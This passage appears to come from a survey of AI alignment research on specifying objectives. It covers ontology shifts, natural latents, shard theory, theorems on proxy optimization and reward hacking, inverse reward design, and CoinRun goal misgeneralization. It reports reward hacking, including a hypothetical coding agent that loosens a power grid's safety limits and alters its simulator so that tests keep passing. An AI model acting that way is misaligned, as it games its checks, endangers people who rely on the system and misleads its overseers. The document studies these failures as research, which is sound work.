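De Blanc tested the method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four positions and is then replaced by one with five. The best result from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two inner positions of the old one. All the value stayed at the right end, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand one step from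 the right end, the same map would have given the new fourth position a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and acknowledged that it is impractical for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. The search sometimes settled on suboptimal maps, even for a corridor with five positions. More fundamentally, the procedure needs both models written out as states and transitions, and a designer doesn't have that description when the model is a large neural network.

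*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a successful translation more precisely than earlier work. It treats an ontology as a function that describes situations by the strength of various features. A linear translation must recover one ontology's description exactly from the other's. If a system counts three carbon-12 diamonds and two carbon-14 diamonds, adding the counts gives a person's count of five. If it counts only sparkling objects, no translation exists, because five diamonds and five sparkling pieces of glass have the same description. The definition can establish whether a translation exists between two known ontologies, but it doesn't identify the features inside a trained network.

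### Things that exist only in someone's model

The designer's concept may also turn out to refer to nothing. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) considers a person who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

Wentworth's general claim is that people mostly value latent variables, the things a model infers instead of observing directly. Nobody's eyes deliver trees or other people's happiness as raw data. An idealized person with a world model M chooses the action a that maximizes

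E[u(X) | a, M],

where X stands for the latent variables in M and u is the person's utility function. An AI that uses M to make its predictions inherits any mistakes in it. An AI that uses a better model of its own may find nothing there that corresponds to X, and then u has no input.

Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid this. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and learns from how they rank those worlds. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but can't react to killings that the pictures leave out. The AI could conclude that people want such killings kept out of the news. If people rank the AI's actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all. Someone who lived before modern biology would have had no useful opinion on a plan involving genetic engineering.

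Watching what people choose also misses some of what they care about. A person may hope that somebody who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, but never face a choice that affects whether this is true, so no record of the person's behaviour would reveal the hope.

Ghosts are an extreme case, and people usually cope when they lose a belief of this kind. Someone who burns incense for ghosts may also do it because their family always has, or because it smells nice. Those reasons remain after the person stops believing in ghosts, and most of their other values never involved ghosts. Wentworth's formula describes an idealized agent with one fixed utility function, so it makes the loss look more complete than it often is for people. But someone still has to work out which of the other reasons mattered, and an AI could get this wrong.

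Trees are more promising. Wentworth argues that "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so examining one tree helps predict others. A system that thinks very differently would have reason to notice the same pattern.

### Would different systems form the same concepts?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different learning systems would arrive at many of the same concepts. If that holds for diamond, the system would already have the concept, and a designer would only have to find it, not define it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of the hypothesis under strict conditions.

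Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once the variable is known. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to determine it. The theorem is that Alice's natural latent is a function of Bob's variable, whichever variable Bob uses.

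Take two chips from one block of unknown material, which is either diamond or glass. Each chip reveals the material, and apart from that their shapes have nothing to do with each other. The material is therefore a natural latent. Suppose Bob uses some other variable, and that one of its values leaves a 50% chance of diamond. Mediation makes the two chips independent once that value is known, so there would be a

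0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

chance that the first chip is diamond and the second is glass. This never happens, because they come from the same block. Bob's variable must therefore settle what the material is, even if he thinks of it in terms of hardness or the way light bends.

Conversely, if Alice wants a concept that Bob is certain to be able to express, she has to choose one that either chip alone would reveal, because Bob is allowed to use either chip as his variable.

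The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one of the paper's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about which side won the first is about 0.058 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

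The guarantee holds only if the agents agree on the observations and how to divide them, and if each agent's variable explains everything the two observations share. Natural latents don't always exist, and even when one does, the theorem doesn't show where to find the matching variable inside Bob's model.

Human values may be the hardest case. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) points out that work on natural latents repeatedly discusses gases, dogs and trees, but very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. One reader discussing the post doubted that even "chair" is a natural latent, since chairs vary so much in shape and what they share is that a person can sit on them.

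Yudkowsky made a related objection to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects less overlap between AI and human concepts about actions, and much less for concepts that depend on the thinker's own makeup. He includes human values in this last group, along with "easy to understand", because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that AI concepts will be fundamentally alien where it matters. If they are, he considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable.

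Systems that learn from people seem unlikely to have completely alien concepts. Another reader of the post argued that an AI with no human concepts couldn't learn about electrons from physics books, because it couldn't understand the books. But a system could share enough concepts to read physics and still lack a good match for "kind" or "fair".

### What the evidence on networks shows

Wentworth and Lorell think that convergence is the default. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could mean. Researchers have also looked inside neural networks and found concepts that people recognize, and developers can graft parts of networks together or merge whole networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and others, 2024) as evidence that modern networks largely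 converge on common internal representations.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Developers often merge language models that started as copies of one model, so we can't infer much from their compatibility about models trained separately. Most large networks also learn from text and pictures made by people, so they may agree because their training data is similar. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments might divide the world into different categories.

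A model's categories can also differ from people's in surprising places. A study published in May 2026 gave language models and people the same sorting tasks, and the models classified several vegetables as fruit and some things that aren't weapons as weapons. The judge that Gumbsch and colleagues used for robot videos apparently misidentified a blue stick as red. These results compare models with people, so they don't refute the claim that models resemble one another. For an objective, though, the match with people matters more, because two models that share a mistake would still agree with each other.

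Even a perfect match in concepts would not determine what a system pursues. Two systems can both distinguish diamond from glass while only one of them pursues diamond. Brown and Young's maze agents used the same type of network, but their preferences depended on what they had learned to seek earlier.

Yudkowsky also doubted that machine learning can reliably point a system at an intended concept, even if the system has it. Wentworth didn't expect training to do this reliably either, and hoped that researchers would learn to find the concept inside the system and direct the system at it by other means.

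### Training a value without a definition

Turner is more hopeful about training in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which describes how fairly simple techniques might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. The AI wouldn't have to maximize the number of diamonds, which Turner considers a much harder and less natural goal to train. The proposal is only a test of whether designers can choose what an AI comes to value, so it would count as a success even if the AI killed everyone.

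In the first stage of training, a network learns to predict large amounts of varied data and forms a concept of diamond in the process. It then learns to imitate people in a simulation who move towards diamonds. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for getting near diamonds. Each reward strengthens whatever in the network led to the successful action. If the diamond concept was part of that, it gains more influence over later decisions. Nobody has to write a definition of diamond for the AI, although the training program needs some way to locate the diamonds.

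The plan depends on the reward strengthening the diamond concept rather than something that accompanies it. Nate Soares thinks the AI would end up with many other goals, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. In a reply to *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner asks why the AI would value these things instead of diamonds, rather than as well as diamonds. He agrees that the diamond value may not form properly and calls this one of the main ways the plan could fail, but he thinks simple changes to the training will plausibly fix it.

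Extra values can do harm even if the AI also values diamonds. Suppose it values a diamond at 1, of which 0.7 comes from the glitter and 0.3 from the material. Glass has the same glitter, and a diamond takes ten times as much work to make. With enough resources for 10 diamonds, the AI could make 100 pieces of glass instead:

10 × 1 = 10 for diamonds, 100 × 0.7 = 70 for glass.

It would make only glass. If it had a separate value for diamonds that no amount of glass could satisfy, it would probably make some of both, which is closer to Turner's goal.

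The game experiments support Soares on this point. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, and another agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Those agents learned from scratch, though, while Turner's would start with a concept of diamond. Training could also include glass, loose glitter and diamonds in dull settings, so that the false targets stop earning rewards. The designer would have to think of these alternatives in advance or have a program that generates them.

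Soares also doubts that training on diamonds alone would produce a capable mind. An AI that only walks towards diamonds doesn't learn to think, and if the designers add harder tasks to teach it, those tasks may give it other values. Turner could respond by placing diamonds at the end of harder tasks, such as mazes. The AI would then practise solving problems to reach diamonds, but it might also come to value solving mazes, as the agents in the keys-and-chests game came to overvalue keys.

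A value learned in this way might be more robust to new physics than a formula is. The diamond concept and its influence on decisions are parts of the same network, so further learning could refine the concept without disconnecting it from decisions. But if the AI later built a better model of matter alongside the old one, its decisions might still depend on the old concept, and somebody would have to check whether that concept and the new model still classified the same stones as diamonds.

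## How much is lost when the objective leaves something out

A system whose objective only counts diamonds would have no reason to protect anything else, even if it could recognize diamonds in any ontology. The objective gives a world with people and a world without them the same score if both contain the same number of diamonds. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out when such an omission leaves the designer worse off than before the system started.

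### Two attributes and 100 units

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about. True utility, U, rises with every attribute. The proxy includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those. The system can reach only states that require no more resources than are available, and each attribute has a lower bound. The system moves through these states until the proxy is as high as possible.

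Suppose two attributes, x and y, share 100 units of a resource, and U = log x + log y (natural logarithms). The proxy rewards only x, and the system starts with almost all of the resource in y.

| x | y | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 99.99 | 0 |

The first 49 units that the system moves raise U by 3.2, and the next 49 lower it by the same amount. Moving less than one more unit lowers U by another 4.6. After that, U falls by about 2.3 each time y shrinks to a tenth of its size, with no lower limit. A developer who checked the proxy against U only over the first 49 units would have found that they agreed perfectly.

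Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. If y were still above its bound, the system could raise the proxy by moving a little from y to x, so it wouldn't have settled. This isn't always harmful. If U were x + y, for example, every split of the 100 units would be worth 100.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that, for every level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. Optimization then eventually pushes U to u or below, for any u we choose. In the example, y has to be able to fall to about 0.01 for U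 to reach 0. U falls without limit as y approaches zero, even though the system keeps x near 100 and so isn't minimizing U.

Compactness usually results from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/x for x and 1/y for y. When x is 99 and y is 1, a unit spent on y adds 99 times as much utility as a unit spent on x, but the proxy gives the system no reason to spend it on y.

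They also simulated a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If none can fall below zero, the best result is 5 each, or 20 in total. Optimizing a proxy made of only revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 each for those two and zero for the others, or 14.1 in total. A site that started with 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, would end up worse off. In their simulation, every proxy made of two attributes eventually brought U below its starting value.

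### When a lower bound limits the damage

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that omitted attributes fall to their lower bounds but has two objections to the compactness condition.

One is that it is too weak, because it implies a loss only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. If y can't fall below 10, the system stops at 90/10, where U is 6.8, so a designer who started at 1/99 has gained 2.2.

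The other problem is that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest value. The product xy ranks all the splits in the example in the same order as U, falling from 2,500 at 50/50 to 99 and then to 1. The system makes the same harmful trades, but the product never falls below 0, so compactness fails and the theorem no longer applies. Whether the condition holds can therefore depend on the scale used to express the same preferences.

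Neth proposes two alternatives:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every reachable state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every reachable state in which it is at that bound is worse than the present.

Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy never gives the best result. Under Actual Balance, it eventually gives a worse result than doing nothing. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than others, so neither condition needs a precise scale of utility.

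Neth also defines two measures of loss. Ideal loss is the highest reachable utility minus the final utility. Actual loss is the starting utility minus the final utility.

| Lower bound of y | Start (x/y) | Final U | Ideal loss | Actual loss | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/99 | 6.8 | 1.0 | −2.2 (a gain) | Fails |
| 10 | 50/50 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Holds |
| 0.01 | 1/99 | 0 | 7.8 | 4.6 | Holds |

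Minimal Balance holds in all three rows. The ideal loss is also the most the designer should give up to measure the true utility and maximize that instead, which is 1.0 in the first two rows.

Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove. Once we know that the system will drive y to its minimum, and that any state with y at its minimum is worse than the present, little remains to prove. A designer can use it to decide what to check: how far each omitted attribute could fall, and whether any gain elsewhere could make up for that. Like compactness, it concerns only where optimization ends, not how long the proxy remains useful.

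### Proxies that never rank two policies the wrong way

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and they ask which proxies avoid this. They assume nothing about resources.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving out only the kitchen is safe, because the robot can't then raise its reward by choosing a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner.

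But this holds only if the robot's policy is a fixed choice of rooms. Suppose it can also act at random. Policy A cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Policy B cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. A scores 0.6 on the proxy and B scores 0.5, but the owner values A at 0.6 and B at 1.5.

The main theorem generalizes this. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. When the possible policies include all randomized ones, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is unhackable only if the two are equivalent.

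The proof is simplest for policies that can choose randomly between two plans at the start. Suppose one plan is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. (If no such plans exist, the rewards already disagree.) Now suppose some other policy is worth as much as a mixture of these plans with a 30% chance of the best one under the proxy, but a 70% chance under the true reward. The proxy then ranks this policy below a 50:50 mixture, while the true reward ranks it above. The rewards avoid such conflicts only if the two percentages are equal for every policy, which makes the rewards equivalent.

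The theorem still applies to the set of policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, and to the set that are nearly deterministic. If the set of policies is finite and the policies don't all behave alike, a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward always exists, but it may not simplify the true reward much. In an environment with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, which form six pairs. Skalse and colleagues found that such a proxy could assign equal value to both policies in only one of those pairs.

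The theorem doesn't measure how much is lost. A proxy that assigns the three rooms values of 1, 1 and 0.99 is also hackable, since it ranks a 99.5% chance of a clean attic above a guaranteed clean kitchen, but the owner loses only 0.005 from this mistake. Skalse and colleagues also point out that an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue that outcome.

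### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), who had earlier studied rewards that mix means with ends, ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much a designer would have to communicate to make an objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. The designer fixes a proxy in advance, and an agent that knows the environment then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

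They compare the result with two reference values. The first is the most a policy can earn when it is chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is what a highly capable agent achieves for the designer when it maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect this to be much worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold t between the two values.

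Let v be the second reference value plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the highest probability, over all outcomes, that an agent trying to produce a given outcome could do so, averaged over the environments it might face. If the agent's performance is at least t, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) · [t log₂(t/v) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − v))].

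The bracket grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, the proxy has to identify about 1,000 safe outcomes for the agent to expect to reach one.

With t = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs about 4,000 bits if p is one in 1,000, and 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, if p is one in a billion. Making v a thousand times smaller only raises the bracket to about 9 bits, so the number of bits needed depends far more on p than on v.

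Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. The agent's proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. The designer could rule out this failure, but not every failure like it. The researchers suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes, which would be infeasible.

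The terabyte figure seems too high here. A terabyte is the amount needed to write out a whole outcome, but the bracket depends on how rare good outcomes are. With t = 0.5, the bracket reaches a terabyte only if v is below 1/2^(16 trillion). Values that small are conceivable when outcomes are long histories, but the example gives no reason to prefer them to values that lead to half a gigabyte.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models do generalize, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes form known groups with the same reward within each group, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, but this assumes that an agent can reach either all of a group's outcomes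 or none. If instead a group has 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, the agent has about a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one, and the factor falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against objectives that list outcomes one by one, but a much weaker one against objectives that capture what good outcomes have in common.

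### A scale for how bad the result is

In an early version of the other paper, the same researchers used a definition of the lower reference value that depended on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would probably do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* calls that dependence problematic and replaces the definition with one that doesn't involve such an agent.

It has two reference points. Baseline value is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what the designer gets from a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences and that a very short computer program can describe. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

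V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

In the paper's grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. (The match with the 7.8 in the two-attribute example is a coincidence.) About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state people have already created, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. On this scale, an agent that achieves 7.7 has done about 1% of the possible damage, like a robot that knocks over a vase, while one that achieves 0.78 has undone 90% of the benefit.

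Minecraft illustrates the lower point. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. A program of a few symbols can fill every cell at random, and the result would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks. Losing the city this way would be a catastrophe for the player, but still better than the worst case, which for a player with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spiders.

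This scale distinguishes a slightly disappointing agent from a ruinous one, which hackability can't do. But it is only a definition, and it gives no probability that any agent will end up near the bottom. It also assumes that people's past and continuing efforts have made things better than a random arrangement.

### Stopping early, holding things still and changing the proxy

In the two-attribute example, a system that stopped at 50/50 would have done as well as possible with a proxy that ignores y. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximizes the expected proxy reward, multiplied by λ, minus a measure of how far it has moved from a harmless starting policy. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some λ above zero let the agent do better than the starting level. The proof requires that some of the equally promising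 starting policies turn out better than others. It doesn't show how to find λ, and the gain may be tiny.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other limits. One requires the system to keep every omitted attribute constant, so it can't do harm by draining them. If the proxy scores the remaining attributes as the designer would, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the designer would have to get the system to preserve things that nobody has listed. This limit can also leave the system with nothing to do, as in the example, where every unit of x has to come from y.

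The other limit is to replace the proxy regularly with one that covers the attributes that are currently most sensitive. From a 1/99 split, the designer would reward x until x and y were equally sensitive. If the designer checks after every 10 units, the system stops at 51/49, almost the best split. If the first check comes after 98 units, the system is already at 99/1. The guarantee therefore requires the system to change the world slowly relative to how often the designer checks. It also requires that the system doesn't waste resources, because a wasteful one could destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x.

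Neth objects that this plan requires measuring every attribute at some point, along with its effect on true utility. A designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding plan is to stop the system whenever things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell when harm is delayed or has other causes. The plan also requires that the system let people switch it off.

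### Which premises hold for systems trained now

The objectives are certainly incomplete, just as CoastRunners' score left out progress along the course. The theorem from Skalse and colleagues requires little else. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it allows policies that choose their actions partly at random, as many trained policies do. So we should expect almost any practical proxy to be hackable, but of the results here, this one implies the least about harm.

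The premise of unlimited optimization doesn't hold. According to Marklund and colleagues, developers often stop reinforcement learning early and keep language models close to their pretrained versions. They also usually freeze the parameters before deployment, so a deployed system isn't explicitly maximizing the training reward. The results may apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, as Marklund and colleagues write, but the catastrophe also requires an agent that fully maximizes that objective.

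The other premises are only partly true. The theorems about loss assume a fixed objective, but developers revise theirs between training runs. Training also combines rewards for outcomes with imitation of human text, and the imitation part scores the model's actions directly. The theoretical model with limited resources assumes that the system can drain every omitted attribute, but most current systems control only a small part of what people care about. A coding agent with access to a power grid's safety limits fits this assumption much better than one that can only suggest changes for an engineer to review.

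These limits on training don't guarantee safety. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a frozen system might still behave as if it were maximizing an objective, and under what conditions it would be safe. Neth expects optimization to increase if developers continue to scale up computing power. In the two-attribute example, more optimization helps until the split is even and then does harm. The proxy rises steadily throughout, so its value doesn't show when the harm begins.

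## Treating the written objective as evidence of what was meant

The theorems about lost value assume that a system treats its proxy as a complete statement of what the designer wants, and minimax regret training needs a reward that is correct even in rare levels. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a system that treats the written reward as evidence about a true reward it can't observe. They compare this to how a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

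The central assumption is that designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. This gives the system reason to trust the proxy in situations like those in training, but not in others, which the designer may never have considered.

### The posterior, part by part

The method describes each path by its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and a path's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Let w̃ be the proxy's weights, M̃ the training environment, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃. The probability that w is the true reward is then

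P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w) · P(w).

- P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the system sees the proxy.
- w·φ̃ is the average reward that the proxy's training behaviour would earn if w were the true reward.
- β expresses how good the designer is at choosing proxies. At β = 0, the proxy carries no information.
- Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, a w that gives a high reward to all behaviour would look likely, even though it doesn't explain why the designer chose this proxy over the others.

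In an invented example, a robot can reach its target by crossing eight cells of dirt or five cells of grass. The designer's proxy reward subtracts 1 point per dirt cell and 2 per grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt path. She could instead have subtracted 1 point per grass cell, and the robot would have taken the grass path. Suppose the true reward is −1 per dirt cell, either −1 or −3 per grass cell, and either 19 or −21 per lava cell. The training environment has no lava.

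If grass is worth −3, the dirt path is worth −8 and the grass path −15. With β = 1, the designer writes her proxy with probability e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁵), or 99.9%. If grass is worth −1, the grass path is worth −5, and the probability falls to 4.7%.

| Grass | Lava | Prior | Probability of writing this proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19 | 25% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| −1 | −21 | 25% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
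| −3 | 19 | 25% | 99.9% | 47.7% |
| −3 | −21 | 25% | 99.9% | 47.7% |

The proxy raises the probability that grass is worth −3 from 50% to about 95%. With β = 0.1, the probability would rise only to 61%. The odds on lava stay even, whatever weight the designer's code gives it.

Z(w) is very hard to calculate because the program has to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sampled some proxies or replaced Z(w) with a sum over possible paths. The second method amounts to applying inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated the proxy's training behaviour β times.

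### Lavaland

A robot that is uncertain about lava's reward may still cross it. Suppose the robot must choose between a 12-cell detour over dirt and a 6-cell route that crosses one lava cell. Lava is worth −1 on average, the same as dirt, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot maximize the worst-case reward instead. The short route is then worth −26 (−5 for the dirt and −21 for the lava) and the detour is worth −12, so the robot takes the detour.

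Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option looks safest. If the designer scores the starting state as zero under every candidate reward function, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In a preliminary comparison, scoring the average training behaviour as zero worked best.

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In one version, the robot could sense lava but the designer hadn't considered it. In another, two sensors agreed on every terrain in training, but one classified lava as target and the other as grass. A robot that followed the proxy literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the target, which both sensors classified the same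 way.

Two harder versions had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers that depended on its terrain. The designer wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version the designer fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples, and in the other the designer trained a classifier on the three known terrains. The robot entered lava in fewer runs when it used inverse reward design than when it followed the proxy literally, even though nobody had told it that lava existed.

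The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier had to label each lava cell as one of the known terrains. If each of five lava cells has a 10% chance of looking like the target, 41% of maps contain at least one false target.

These results show that the inference can work in small environments where the right reward is among the possibilities. The prior has to include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also needs a prior and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. The 2017 model treats the designer's errors as random, although people often repeat the same mistake. Caution also makes the robot miss good opportunities. If the lava in the example is really worth 19, the robot takes a route worth −12 instead of one worth 14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a giant pot of gold that the robot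 would avoid for the same reason.

### From a paintbrush to modelling clay

A person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class may want it to pack modelling clay next time. A worst-case planner would probably not pack the clay. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer why the person packed the paintbrush and extend the robot's reward to new objects.

The program gives GPT-4o two sets of movements in the same scenes, those the person preferred and default ones such as the shortest path. The model infers an intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". In a new scene, it receives this intent and matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or labels it a distractor. If f is this substitution and ξ′ is a path in the new scene, the robot's reward is

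R̃(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′)),

where R is the old reward function, with no further training.

Suppose the reward R gives 5 points for putting the paintbrush in the bag. If the goal is "pack art supplies", clay counts the same as the paintbrush and also earns 5. If the goal is "set aside painting supplies", clay is a distractor and earns nothing, while watercolours earn 5.

Amin and colleagues compared this with matching objects by the similarity of their images or text descriptions, and with asking the language model without giving it an intent. Image and text similarity tended to match a paintbrush with a broomstick or a toothbrush rather than with clay. Without an intent, the language model often rejected objects that mattered.

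The main test used four simulated tasks and more than 50 objects. For 250 pairs of paths per scene, the researchers checked whether the reward predicted which path the user preferred. GIFT's success rate was 20% better than the next best method's on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and 7% better on keeping liquids away from electronics and sweeping paper away from a spill. With demonstrations from a real robot arm, its rewards were also higher for packing the clay and storing an iPhone.

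In the simulations, the researchers chose a clear intent and generated the preferred paths from it. But a small set of real demonstrations may fit several intents, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may infer one that is too broad or too narrow. GIFT doesn't yet measure its confidence or abstain when confidence is low. It also relies on correct object labels, which a camera system may not provide.

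The paper includes a bound on the error from substitution. If K is the similarity between a new state and its substitute, from 0 to 1, and the reward changes by at most L times 1 − K, then the total error is at most

L · Σ(1 − K).

With L = 1 and K = 0.95 on each of 20 steps, the error is at most 1 point. But in the experiments the model only judged objects relevant or irrelevant, so K was 1 or 0. Whenever the model accepts a match, the bound gives an error of zero, even if the match is wrong, so the bound is reassuring only if the similarity judgments are sound.

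### Discounting uncertain rewards

A simpler idea is to keep the proxy but give it less weight where it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several estimates of how much reward an action will lead to and also collects ratings from several annotators. With the settings used in the experiments, the agent scores an action as

J = μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ),

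where μ is the average estimate, σₘ measures how much the estimates disagree, and σₕ measures how much the annotators disagree. An action with μ = 8, σₘ = 1 and σₕ = 2 scores 2, so the agent prefers a certain gain of 3. But the formula works backwards for losses. If μ is −8, the same uncertainty gives a score of −2, and the agent prefers this action to a certain loss of 3.

Singha reports that the method cut visits to deceptive reward traps by 93.6% on a 10-by-10 grid, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 runs. The evidence is weak. Singha simulated the annotators and made one of them five times as erratic on the traps as elsewhere, so the uncertainty signal partly revealed where the traps were. In another comparison, the paper reports 10 trap visits on this grid, also over the last 100 runs.

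On the smallest grid, the agent's true return was −4.0. At −0.1 per step, this is what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal. Singha gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, but the difference is 13.1.

These results don't establish that the method lets an agent avoid traps and still do its task. The method also requires two to three times as much compute for training. Discounting by uncertainty may still be useful where errors come with high uncertainty, but it would have done little for the robot-video judge Robometer, which was often confident about the wrong drawer.

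### Asking for help in CoinRun

An uncertain agent can also ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this with an agent trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right end. They trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. In 1,000 test levels, the first agent could ask the expert which action to take next. The researchers measured its reliance on the expert as the share of steps on which it asked.

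In one group of methods, the agent asked whenever it was unusually unsure which action to take. All of these methods did better than never asking, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking that late would help little if the agent's mistake had already broken something.

Another group of methods used a program that detects unusual images or unusual activity in the agent's network. They did only about as well as asking at random, which clearly beat the first group. Random questions have the advantage of being spread over the level, so an agent that asks on 10% of steps has an 88% chance of asking at least once in the 20 steps before it reaches the coin.

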